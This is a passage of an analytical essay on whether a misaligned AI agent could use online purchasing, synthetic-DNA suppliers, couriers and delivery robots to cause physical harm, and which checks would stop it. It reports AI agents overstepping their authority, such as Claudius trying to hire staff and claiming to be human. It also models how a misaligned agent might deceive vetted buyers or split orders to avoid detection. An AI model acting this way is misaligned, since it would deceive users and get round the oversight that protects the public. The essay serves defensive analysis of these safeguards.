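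*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government began with voluntary guidance in 2010, which industry turned into its own standards. The government revised the guidance in 2023. In April 2024, the White House released a framework that required anyone who took federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order in May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left the rules uncertain for about eighteen months.

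The White House issued the replacement, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

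The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They have to refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. Like a spending limit that a card network enforces, this check doesn't rely on the good behaviour of the person or agent who submits the job.

A funded institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university that lets agents place laboratory orders would therefore have a strong reason to control which suppliers the agents use.

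The policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers, though it encourages suppliers to screen every order. Many suppliers already follow a common protocol through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack considers this useful but "largely an honor system", and wants Congress to require screening. His company already pays for screening, so it would benefit commercially from a universal rule, though that doesn't make him wrong about the need for one.

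Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. NTI wants lawmakers to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have also asked for such a law. They signed an open letter in June, alongside Nobel laureates and the leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The four AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but their leaders' support for a check at the supplier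 suggests that they don't want to rely on refusals alone.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand also have screening initiatives, which Hopkins (2026) discusses in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She suggests American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

### Judging the item and judging the purpose

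Nearly all of these checks examine either the item or the buyer. The catalogue filter checks whether the shop sells wine, and the courier checks that the customer is at least 21. Neither step involves asking what she plans to do with the bottle, which would be a strange question for wine.

A seller can infer very little about a buyer's purpose from most goods. Someone who buys a ladder may want to clean the gutters, pick apples or climb through a neighbour's window. A shop that refused to sell ladders would inconvenience many legitimate buyers and prevent very few burglaries. Specialist technology has the same problem. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* notes that synthetic DNA can drive significant progress but also carries a risk of accidental or deliberate misuse.

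Shops could ask every customer for a reason, but this would take an enormous amount of work. Alibaba's Qwen took 120 million orders in six days, almost all of them for ordinary reasons such as wanting a milk tea. If an employee had spent one minute asking about each order, this would have taken two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work.

Specialist suppliers can more easily ask how a product will be used because they have fewer customers, and they have more reason to ask because they have more to lose from a bad sale. They can't observe the purpose directly, but they can compare the stated use with the institution's work and past orders, and ask someone there to confirm it. These checks catch explanations that don't fit the customer. When a suitable institution gives a plausible explanation, the supplier relies largely on that institution to know what its own people and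 software are doing.

An agent makes a supplier's checks harder in one respect, because the person who answers the supplier's questions may not have decided to place the order. Suppose a laboratory's agent adds an unusual item to a routine order and writes a sensible justification. The supplier might ask the laboratory to confirm it, and an employee who trusts the agent might say yes without checking. Purchase approval has the same problem when a user confirms a basket she hasn't read.

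### What grocery orders leave out

Sellers want as many customers as possible for goods like Muse's sneakers and Qwen's milk teas. The delivery of these items is evidence of easy access to goods that nobody tries to control, but not to the goods on which catastrophic scenarios depend.

The Random Darknet Shopper obtained restricted goods, but from sellers who ignored such controls, so its purchases are not evidence that it could have opened an account with a laboratory supplier.

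This supports the insufficiency version of the objection. Lee's robot factory would be too big to hide, and restricted goods extend his point to some purchases small enough to fit in an envelope, because the supplier still asks who wants them and why.

However, the existence of a rule doesn't prove that every seller applies it well. Successful grocery orders don't show that the controls on restricted goods work either, because groceries would arrive just as reliably if those controls were poor. Judging the controls requires direct evidence about them.

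### If someone else does the buying

One objection is that a misaligned agent wouldn't need to pass these checks itself, because it could use the payment or deception that Yudkowsky and Soares describe to get a vetted person or firm to buy the goods. A licensed buyer with a real laboratory would satisfy the supplier, since the checks are meant to confirm those credentials.

This reply is somewhat persuasive because the checks aren't independent. If three independent checks each stopped nine improper orders in ten, only one in a thousand would get through. But if the supplier, the bank and the courier all trust an order because it comes from a licensed laboratory, most of the protection depends on whether people inside vetted organisations like the laboratory would notice a strange request and refuse it.

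There is little evidence on this. We can't infer much about professionals from the people who turned up for the Halloween parade that didn't exist, because those people risked only a wasted evening. A professional who makes an improper purchase risks a licence, a career and perhaps prison, and may also know enough to recognise what the goods could do.

Researchers could study the question with harmless goods. If a firm's managers agreed, an agent could ask purchasing staff for something odd, such as forty garden gnomes for a dental practice, and the researchers could count how many staff asked why, checked with a colleague or simply placed the order. They would also need to run the study with staff who normally handle restricted goods, who have more training and more to lose. The reply would look considerably stronger if nearly everyone ordered the gnomes, but weaker if the trained staff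 nearly always asked questions, at least for agents about as persuasive as the one in the study.

Such a study would measure what an agent can get people to do when researchers tell it to try. To show that a misaligned agent would do this for its own ends, researchers would also need cases in which an agent sought out a vetted buyer without being told to and hid its reason for doing so.

A firm could also give its purchasing agent standing permission to buy restricted goods, so that the agent would not need to persuade anyone. The supplier would then be trusting the firm, which would be trusting the agent. Firms can avoid this fairly easily by letting agents reorder unrestricted goods, such as gloves, and requiring a named, qualified employee to approve anything restricted. A survey of how many laboratories already require this approval would be better evidence about the risk than examples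 of agents ordering groceries.

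## Where does the order go, and what does the courier know?

Once the shop accepts the order for lentil soup, people do most of the remaining work. The dependence version relies on these people because any of them could refuse. Whether they would refuse depends a good deal on what they know about the order, and delivery companies' own instructions suggest they usually know very little.

### From the shelf to the doorstep

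The picker knows the most about the goods. Her phone lists the lentils, onions, carrots and stock, and she handles every item. She may also see the customer's notes about the order or its delivery, which the American grocery delivery company Shipt describes in its worker guide, *Understanding the Order Details Screen*. She doesn't see whether the customer or an agent wrote the list or a note asking for firm carrots.

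The shopper may never learn where the food goes, because Instacart offers some jobs that are only shopping and others that are only delivery. When two people split an order this way, the person delivering it may not see what was bought. A single job can also include up to four customers' orders.

Couriers see a short summary of a job before deciding whether to take it. According to SkipTheDishes' *The Delivery Experience*, the summary includes the total pay, the pickup and delivery locations, and the estimated driving distance. The screen described in DoorDash's *Redesigned Accept Modal* can also show a delivery deadline, any equipment the courier needs, and whether the order contains alcohol. Couriers can use these details to judge whether the pay is worth the drive, but can't tell from them what the order is for.

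Under DoorDash's *Integration requirements*, a business that books a courier for its own customers must send the delivery address and the customer's first name and phone number. A list of the goods is optional unless the business delivers restricted goods, and couriers use the list mainly to check that they have collected everything. There is no field for who or what composed the order, or for what the customer plans to do with the goods. Parcel records can contain even less. One of Uber's sample delivery records describes the contents only as "1 X Small Box".

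At the door, the courier hands over the order or leaves it, and records proof of delivery. Uber's *Proof of Delivery* lets businesses choose a signature, barcode scan, photograph, PIN or identity document, and the app automatically prompts the courier for a photograph when an order is left at the door. In an example from Uber Eats' *A guide to proof of delivery*, the courier photographs one customer's dog food in the lobby, but checks the identification of a neighbour in the same building before handing over a prescription.

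| Step | What the worker usually sees | What the worker may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and packing | Items, quantities and notes | Who composed the list; sometimes the address |
| Accepting the job | Pay, distance and locations | The goods |
| Driving | Address, first name, phone number and instructions | Who chose the goods, and why |
| Leaving or handing over | The door, and sometimes the recipient | What happens to the goods afterwards |

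A photograph of the soup ingredients on the doorstep proves that they arrived, but not that anyone wanted them. Uber makes delivery photographs available to businesses for only 30 days, so a customer who finds a strange charge on her monthly statement may be too late to see the picture unless the shop saved a copy.

The courier is often easier to identify than the customer. According to DoorDash's *DashLink Runner FAQs*, couriers who collect parcels from DoorDash's sites must show identification that matches their account, then scan each parcel as they load it. If a parcel causes trouble, investigators can quickly identify the courier, but the courier may know only the address.

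### The address as a checkpoint

A false name may not stop a delivery, but a courier has to be able to reach the address. DoorDash's *Create and accept quotes* explains that the company checks whether it serves both the pickup and delivery addresses before it quotes a price. This mostly catches mistakes, such as an agent sending the lentils to its user's old flat in another city.

Shops also compare the delivery address with the billing details. A shop can ask the bank whether the billing address the customer entered matches the one on file for the card, then check whether the goods are going to that address or to one the customer has used before. A mismatch is only weak evidence of fraud, since people send gifts and have parcels delivered to work, so it is usually just one factor in the fraud score. For an expensive order, the shop may ask the customer to confirm the address before shipping.

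This comparison makes it harder for a misaligned agent to spend its user's money without being noticed. If the agent sends the goods to the user's home, the addresses match, but she is the person most likely to know that she didn't order them. She may not see the box if it goes somewhere else, but the mismatch gives the shop a reason to check the order more closely.

An address can also link orders that otherwise look unrelated. Suppose forty customers' agents each order one small box from the same shop, all sent to the same garage. Each customer's account shows one ordinary purchase, but the shop would find all forty if it sorted its orders by address. If the agents used forty different shops, each shop would see only one box. A delivery company that worked for all the shops could still spot the pattern if it looked.

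Workers can make similar connections. A Shipt shopper can save notes about a customer and that customer's address, which reappear when the shopper is next offered an order from the same customer. Nobody else can read these notes, so they help only if the same shopper keeps getting that customer's orders.

Finally, an address usually leads to someone who can answer questions. A shop can phone, and the police can knock on the door. Whoever opens it may not have placed the order, but will often know who lives or works there and what has been arriving. A delivered parcel is therefore easier to investigate than a message or an online payment.

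### Are human couriers a safeguard?

Couriers have the right to refuse jobs. SkipTheDishes says that declining an offer won't get a courier suspended, and Instacart says it never penalises workers for not accepting a job. Uber's *I had an issue with my package delivery* tells customers that drivers are free to cancel a package request for any reason.

Couriers can refuse an order most easily before they accept it, which is also when they know least about it. Under a DoorDash policy, couriers who accept an offer agree to complete it as instructed. They can occasionally cancel before collecting the goods, but have to keep their completion rate above a threshold. A courier who becomes suspicious at the delivery address has already done most of the work, and may have to contact support to find out what to do with the box.

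A courier's refusal may only delay the order, because the company can offer the job to someone else. Suppose an order is odd enough that each courier has a 90% chance of declining it, and the company offers it to up to twenty couriers in turn. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty decline is about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20), so the order goes through about 88% of the time. Reporting the order is much more useful than declining it, because the company can then cancel the job instead of offering it to another courier.

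Uber's package service is a good test of whether couriers report things, because drivers carry packages for strangers. Uber requires the packages to be securely sealed and says that neither it nor the driver is responsible for the contents. Drivers may cancel if a package contains something prohibited, but they aren't allowed to look inside. Business Insider describes a driver who saw what he took to be drugs in a package and drove it to the police. He was nervous while he waited, because the customer could see in the app that he had left the route.

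Other drivers may decide that reporting isn't worth the risk. One in Miami, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Uber Courier Drivers Are Concerned Their Cars Are Being Used*, said the customer has "everything but your last name", including the car's number plate. It is hard to say how common these packages are. Police in Chicago and the Tampa area told reporters they had seen such cases, but several other departments, including Houston's and Washington's, said it wasn't a problem there.

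A courier can unknowingly take part in a crime by doing a job that seems ordinary. In March 2024, scammers phoned an elderly Ohio man, William Brock, threatened him and demanded $12,000 in supposed bond money for a relative. An Uber driver, Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, came to his house to collect a package. Brock assumed she was part of the scam and shot her six times. Investigators said that the scammer had deceived her too, and that she knew nothing about the calls. According to Fortune (2024), she had made no demands, "other than to ask about the package". A jury later convicted Brock of murder, but the prosecutor told reporters after the verdict that the scammers had not been brought to justice, Newsday reported.

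Nothing in these reports suggests that AI was involved, and the scammers presumably wanted money rather than a death. But they did all of this from a distance. Toland-Hall could have refused the job, but she had no reason to, because she had only a false and harmless part of the story. The address led to Brock, another of the scammers' victims, rather than to the scammers themselves.

So human couriers are a reasonable safeguard against a package that leaks, smells or goes to a frightening house, but a poor one against a normal-looking box whose purpose is clear only to someone who knows about the other boxes. This weakens the dependence version for deliveries, although a courier who understood that a parcel was meant to hurt someone might well go to the police, as the driver with the suspected drugs did.

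### Replacing the courier

Robots and drones can replace the courier, but they still make a tiny share of deliveries. Serve Robotics (2026), which runs small delivery robots on American pavements, had about 2,000 of them in June, including 500 in Los Angeles. According to Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, the company completed 99.9% of its deliveries in the third quarter and had revenue of $2.8 million. Even if all of this revenue came from the pavement robots, it would average only about $15 per robot per day, so most of them probably make few deliveries.

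Drones are further along. Zipline (2026), whose drones fly without a pilot, reported in July that it had made more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries, including one million in the past year. Roughly 70% of its flights are in the United States, which suggests about 700,000 American deliveries a year. In August, Zipline (2026) put total US deliveries at 5.5 billion a year, almost all by car, so its drones would make about one in every 8,000. Zipline and Uber plan to reach a million drone deliveries a day, or nearly 7% of that total, but haven't given a date.

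A robot won't become suspicious when it delivers a fifth heavy box to the same garage in a week, turn down a job because a house looks abandoned, or phone the police. This makes little difference for most parcels, because a human courier wouldn't have noticed anything either. It matters more for the few parcels that would have made a person suspicious.

Delivery by robot still involves some people. The Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) explains that a remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the street helps when one of Serve's robots gets stuck or someone attacks it. These workers have no obvious reason to think about what the robot is carrying.

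Serve has also begun letting outside businesses, developers and AI agents book its robots directly, according to *Teslimat uygulamalarının komisyonlarına robotlu çözüm*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Customers supply only the start and end points, and Serve's systems plan the route. An agent could then send an object across a neighbourhood without any courier agreeing to carry it. Serve's employees manually approve each type of delivery to prevent dangerous uses and illegal loads.

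This approval works much like a standing permission. An employee may approve a florist's deliveries, and the robots then carry the florist's boxes for months without anyone considering each one. The employee probably knows more about the sender than a courier would, and can cut off a bad customer from the whole fleet at once. But nobody at Serve necessarily knows what is in a given box.

Cities can also restrict delivery robots. Glendale, California, has imposed a moratorium on them, and Chicago has banned their expansion. Officials worried about crowded pavements and couriers' jobs rather than misaligned agents, but their decisions still limit what an agent can do with robots, much as Amazon's block limits Muse.

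### Someone has to use the goods

The agent can get the lentils delivered to the doorstep, but somebody still has to bring them in and make the soup. Most goods likewise have little physical effect until a person unpacks, assembles or uses them.

Some deliveries require a recipient. Uber tells couriers who can't reach the receiver of a package to wait ten minutes and then try the sender. If that fails, they should cancel the delivery, keep the item safe and ask support to help arrange its return. Leaving an order at the door removes this requirement, but the goods then sit outside until someone takes them.

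If the user receives the goods, a misaligned agent has to get her to use them in a way that serves its goal. That may be easy if she trusts the agent and the request sounds sensible. If she doesn't know why the goods have come, she will probably send them back or leave them in a cupboard. A machine could receive the goods instead, but someone would first have to install it, supply it with power and give it access to the deliveries.

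The need for a recipient also limits how far an agent can hide a plan by splitting it up. It could order planks from one shop, brackets from another and screws from a third, and none of the shops would know that they were for a bookcase. But the person who assembles it will see all the parts. She may still be wrong about what the bookcase is for, but she knows far more than the couriers do. Lee's argument that skilled workers would figure out what they were building therefore applies much better to her than to the couriers.

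There are exceptions, because a purchase can affect people who never see the goods. If agents bought every bottle of children's fever medicine in a town, families there would go without it even if nobody opened the boxes.

When an agent orders a service performed on site, the worker also does the physical work. For example, if a user's agent books a plumber for her broken kitchen tap, the plumber brings the tools and skill and fixes it, and the user doesn't have to assemble or use anything. A service order therefore turns money into a physical change more directly than a grocery order does.

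An agent has to reveal more to a plumber than to a courier. A courier may spend thirty seconds on a delivery without knowing what is in the bag, whereas a plumber has to know what the job is, get into the house and spend perhaps an hour in the kitchen. Someone usually lets her in, and she can ask that person questions. If the work order says to remove a pipe that the house obviously needs, she is likely to notice and stop.

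Laundry falls in between. In June, Serve began a pilot with NoScrubs, a laundry service, in which robots take customers' laundry to their doors. The customer gets clean clothes without washing them herself, but the washing happens elsewhere, so the people who do it learn much less about her home than a cleaner would.

An on-site worker offers more protection when the task reveals more about its purpose. A locksmith will often ask for proof that the customer lives at the address, because opening a stranger's door is an obvious way to help a burglar. A cleaner asked to empty and scrub a spare room has much less reason to ask what the room will be used for.

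## Could a misaligned agent use the same channels at scale?

A seller's check can stop one transaction, as when a locksmith asks for proof of address or a shop cancels a strange order. A misaligned agent with a large aim would need many purchases to go through, but it might still succeed if a few were blocked.

A misaligned agent would need money, accounts that shops accept, people or machines to receive the goods, goods that serve its aim, and enough time before anyone worked out what it was doing. How hard these are to get depends mostly on whose money it spends. The agent might misuse its user's account, many copies of it might each misuse a different user's account, or it might have money of its own.

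| What the agent needs | One agent, its user's account | Many copies, many users' accounts | An agent with its own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Whatever the user's limits allow | A little from each user | What it earns or what someone gives it |
| Accepted accounts | The user's | The users' | One that a person or firm opens |
| Recipients | Usually the user | Thousands of households | People it hires or deceives |
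| Useful goods | Mostly goods on open sale | Mostly goods on open sale | The same, unless its firm holds a licence |
| Time before detection | Until the user notices | Until someone connects the complaints | Possibly months |
| Likely first obstacle | The user | The AI company | Whoever holds the account |

### Whose money is it?

An agent that misuses its user's account already has money and an account that shops accept. Its main obstacle is the user, who gets the bill and usually the parcels. Purchase approvals, spending limits and card alerts let her stop it or limit the loss.

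The misuse a shopper is most likely to miss is too small to matter much to her. A misaligned agent with an unintended preference for one brand of detergent could cost her an extra dollar a month for years, and she might never find out. To have a physical effect large enough to endanger anyone, the agent would probably have to buy things she had no use for, and she is the person best placed to notice those purchases.

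Many copies of an agent could each take a little from a different user. If 10,000 copies each spent $33 without authorisation, they would spend $330,000 in total. If each user had only a 1% chance of complaining, 100 would complain on average, and at least one complaint would be practically certain.

So somebody will report the problem, but a bank that refunds one customer's $33 may see no reason to look further. The company that runs the agent can search its records for similar purchases and stop every copy from buying anything until it understands the cause. But if people have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers, no company can see or stop all the copies.

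The goods would also be spread over 10,000 kitchens. To use them together, the agent would need someone to collect them, or would have to send them to fewer addresses, which would make the orders easier to link to each other.

An agent with its own money has no user who would be surprised by its purchases, but a bank will open an account only for a person or firm. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a new product from the payments company Ant International. Despite the headline, the product is a business account that agents can use under set permissions, so the bank's customer is still a business. In practice, an agent's own money usually belongs to someone else, and the agent can spend it with few questions asked. The account holder can ask more questions or close the account, but may have stopped paying attention.

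The agent also has to get the money from somewhere. Someone can give it a budget, or it can try to earn one.

### Agents with a budget

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, had an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's office lunchroom. The agent, a modified version of Anthropic's model Claude called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took orders from staff over Slack. Retailers delivered the goods and Andon Labs handled the inventory, according to The Decoder. Claudius lost money, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer.

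Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the shop expanded to New York and London. Newer models probably helped, but so did ordinary office procedure. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and gave it an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item.

Anthropic still withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. The better results are therefore good evidence that an agent can find suppliers and set sensible prices, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it could pay by itself.

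Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, to make it more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It also struggled with subtraction. When revenue had reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 target, it calculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

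Anthropic observes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which makes sense because both ran on the same model. This is a bad sign for any company that plans to have one copy of a model check another copy's purchases, because if the buyer is misaligned, the checker may be too.

Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It gave the shop's manager, a Claude-based agent called Luna, a corporate card and told it to turn a profit while spending less than $100,000, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent over the full lease comes to $270,000, so Luna's budget couldn't cover it without sales.

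Luna made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the shop. It advertised for staff on the job site Indeed, interviewed at least one applicant over Zoom and hired two people. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day but persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute. The founders helped with the lease and permits, and Andon Labs formally employs and pays the staff.

By September Luna had $60,000 left. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. If Luna keeps losing about $8,000 a month, the money would last until roughly the end of April 2027, though it isn't clear which of the shop's bills are paid from that balance.

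Some suppliers didn't cooperate either. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the shop opened, mentions growing revenue but also suppliers who stopped replying. A supplier can refuse to deal with an AI agent by ignoring its emails, even without a policy on such agents.

In August, Luna dismissed a human employee for misusing the shop's card to buy snacks and for repeated lateness. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote.

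Andon also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona. In the first week of inventory, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas display its odder purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

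The suppliers had evidently sent these things without objecting. The baristas knew what the café could cook, so they realised that the orders made no sense. Staff at Andon Market also use their judgement. One clerk sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

These trials suggest that an agent can spend a budget far more easily than it can increase one. They also suggest that an agent with a company behind it can find people to receive and use its goods. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Doing this would be much harder without a company to sign the lease, pay the wages and deal with the authorities.

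Poor business sense is an obstacle for now, but it may not last. Claudius went from losing money to mostly avoiding losses in about half a year. Luna was a test of an agent's limits, and its founders never expected the shop to make much money.

### Do agents buy things for themselves?

An agent able to spend $100,000 might have no aims of its own. The strange decisions in these trials have ordinary explanations. Mona seems to have forgotten, or never taken in, that the café had no stove. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which made it run the shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

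Claudius once exceeded its authority by trying to hire someone, which it had no power to do. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, it asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. But it was trying to protect the shop, which was its job, and it backed down when another employee corrected it. Claudius and Cash also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Nobody had asked for this, but without a payment interface they couldn't have bought anything to pursue it.

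Theory gives some reason to expect worse from future agents. Money is useful for almost any aim, so an agent that pursued its aim single-mindedly would try to get more of it. In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace gives the example of a thermostat. An ordinary one turns the heating on and off, but a system that seized every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees might upgrade the house, pay for research and build "a vast mining empire".

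Grace doubts that the economy will mostly demand systems that search for strange new ways to reach their goals. A system can reliably pursue a goal in familiar conditions without doing this. Customers may well prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Short-term goals also give an agent less reason to accumulate money. For example, someone who only wants to win the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't stop to earn money for lessons.

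A grocery agent fits Grace's description fairly well, because its task ends when the soup ingredients arrive. Luna fits it less well, because it was told to make a profit, its shop has a three-year lease, and it has to find its own ways to bring in money. If training does produce agents that gather resources for unintended aims, agents that manage businesses seem more likely to be among them than grocery agents.

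A purchase would suggest a hidden aim if it didn't serve the user, no plausible misreading of her instructions explained it, and the agent tried to conceal it. A surprising purchase isn't enough, since Fowler's eggs were surprising too. Researchers could test for a hidden aim by giving an agent a budget and a chance to buy something useful to itself, such as extra computing time, then comparing its purchases with what it reported.

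### Three hundred small orders

Suppose an agent had $10,000 and tried to buy things for itself. At $33 an order, roughly what Muse paid for the headphones, it could place about 300 orders. Suppose also that each order has a 1% chance of being flagged as suspicious by a shop, bank or courier. That rate is invented for illustration, and real rates will vary a lot.

If each of 300 orders has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance that none is flagged is about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). If one flag is enough to stop everything, the plan will probably fail. If each company deals only with the order it flagged, about three orders fail and 297 arrive. The companies judge orders equally well in both cases, and only their response to a flag differs.

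The table compares the two responses at several flag rates. It assumes that the agent places orders one at a time and that the first flag stops the flagged order and all later ones.

| Chance of a flag per order | Average arrivals if a flag stops one order | Average arrivals if the first flag stops the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297 | 94 |
| 2% | 294 | 49 |
| 10% | 270 | 9 |

If the companies flagged 10% of the agent's orders instead of 1%, without linking them, they would stop only 27 more orders. Linking the orders while still flagging 1% would stop about 200 more. Without linking, the companies would have to flag about 69% of the agent's orders to stop as many, and they would probably turn away a great many honest customers.

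Linking is less effective against a small plan. An agent that needed only 50 deliveries would have about a 61% chance of getting them all before the first flag. Linking is also less effective if many copies of the agent order at once, because most of the parcels may have left the warehouse before anyone investigates.

The assumption that flags are independent matters even more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the goods are too ordinary for anyone to flag, and that otherwise they are odd enough for a 2% flag rate. The average flag rate is still 1%, but the chance of no flags at all rises from 5% to about 50%. If no order looks suspicious, companies have no starting point for tracing the connected orders.

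Linking also has a drawback, because companies will flag honest orders too. American agents may place about seven million orders in 2026, going by eMarketer's forecast and Zuckerberg's average order. If companies flagged 1% of them, there would be 70,000 flags a year, or about 190 a day. If every flag stopped every agent, the agents would be unusable. A flag should instead prompt someone to check related orders, such as those from the same account or to the same address, and stop them if the connection looks real.

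No single shop or card network has enough information to do this alone. The AI company may have the fullest record, because its agent placed every order. But it would have to investigate its own product, and might prefer a harmless explanation.

Any organisation that combined all the companies' records would know an uncomfortable amount about what people buy, so there is good reason to compare records only after something has been flagged, rather than keep a permanent list of everyone's shopping. Still, in the model, noticing which orders belong together helps companies far more than judging each order slightly more accurately.

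### What more copies can and can't do

Copies of an agent have some advantages over human buyers. A person who spends five minutes on an order would need about 21 weeks of full-time work to place 10,000 of them. Ten thousand copies could place them all in five minutes, without getting tired or bored or telling anyone. This is partly why Karnofsky's hypothetical population of several hundred million AIs is worrying.

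But extra copies of the agent speed up only the software's part of an order. Pickers and drivers still work at their own pace, and they notice a rush. Qwen's milk-tea giveaway overwhelmed the app on its first day and left drivers queueing outside shops, even though Alibaba had planned the campaign. An unexplained rush would attract attention sooner, and every order would create a record of the payment and delivery address.

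Placing more orders also mostly gets agents more of the same kinds of goods, because age checks and suppliers' questions apply to every order. Agents could do some harm this way, for example by buying up a town's supply of a medicine, but people would soon notice the shortage.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend much on shopping, because the most dangerous thing the AIs he describes could buy might be a person's help. A large volume of grocery orders is weak evidence about whether AIs could get that help.

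### What extinction would require

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how an AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI could succeed, but not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

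The team looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. They thought extinction was possible through engineered pandemics or the mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. But they judged every scenario immensely hard to carry out, and none could happen by accident.

Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would fail to cause human extinction unless it met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as its objective. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without people after society began to collapse, because there would still be survivors.

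Shopping orders don't help an agent with the objective, and they help very little with control of physical systems. An agent can order consumer goods such as headphones this way, but not a chemical plant. The greenhouse-gas scenario would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas. Moving 300 million tonnes in five-kilogram parcels would require 60 billion parcels, or about eleven years of all American deliveries by Zipline's estimate. Lee's point about the robot factory applies here on an even larger scale.

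Ordinary orders come closest to what a misaligned agent would need in persuasion and concealment, because pickers and couriers will handle an order without being persuaded and rarely know what it is for. But it is much harder to hide the purpose of a project this way when it needs thousands of parcels instead of one.

An AI that had to keep going without people couldn't rely on deliveries either, so a plan based on shopping would lose its supplies just as it began to succeed.

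Yudkowsky and Soares expect robots to weaken this last constraint. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that the longer AIs take to become very intelligent, the more robots there will be for them to take over. They also think AI companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots. Either would matter a great deal, but Serve's pavement robots are nowhere near able to run a power station.

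But Vermeer's team deliberately chose a very high bar, extinction, and set aside global catastrophes and the collapse of society as "not enough". Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI might cause a disaster on that scale, or a much smaller one, without having every ability on the list. The study is therefore better evidence that causing extinction would be difficult than that causing a catastrophe would be.

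An AI could also gain these abilities in a different order. If it already controlled a government, it would have much less need to hide and could give people orders instead of paying them. Vermeer himself thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already seen that AI systems can scheme and deceive.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If they are right, limits on purchase volume would do little, because such a plan might take only a few purchases. The important checks would then be the specialist supplier's questions and the judgement of the people in the laboratory.
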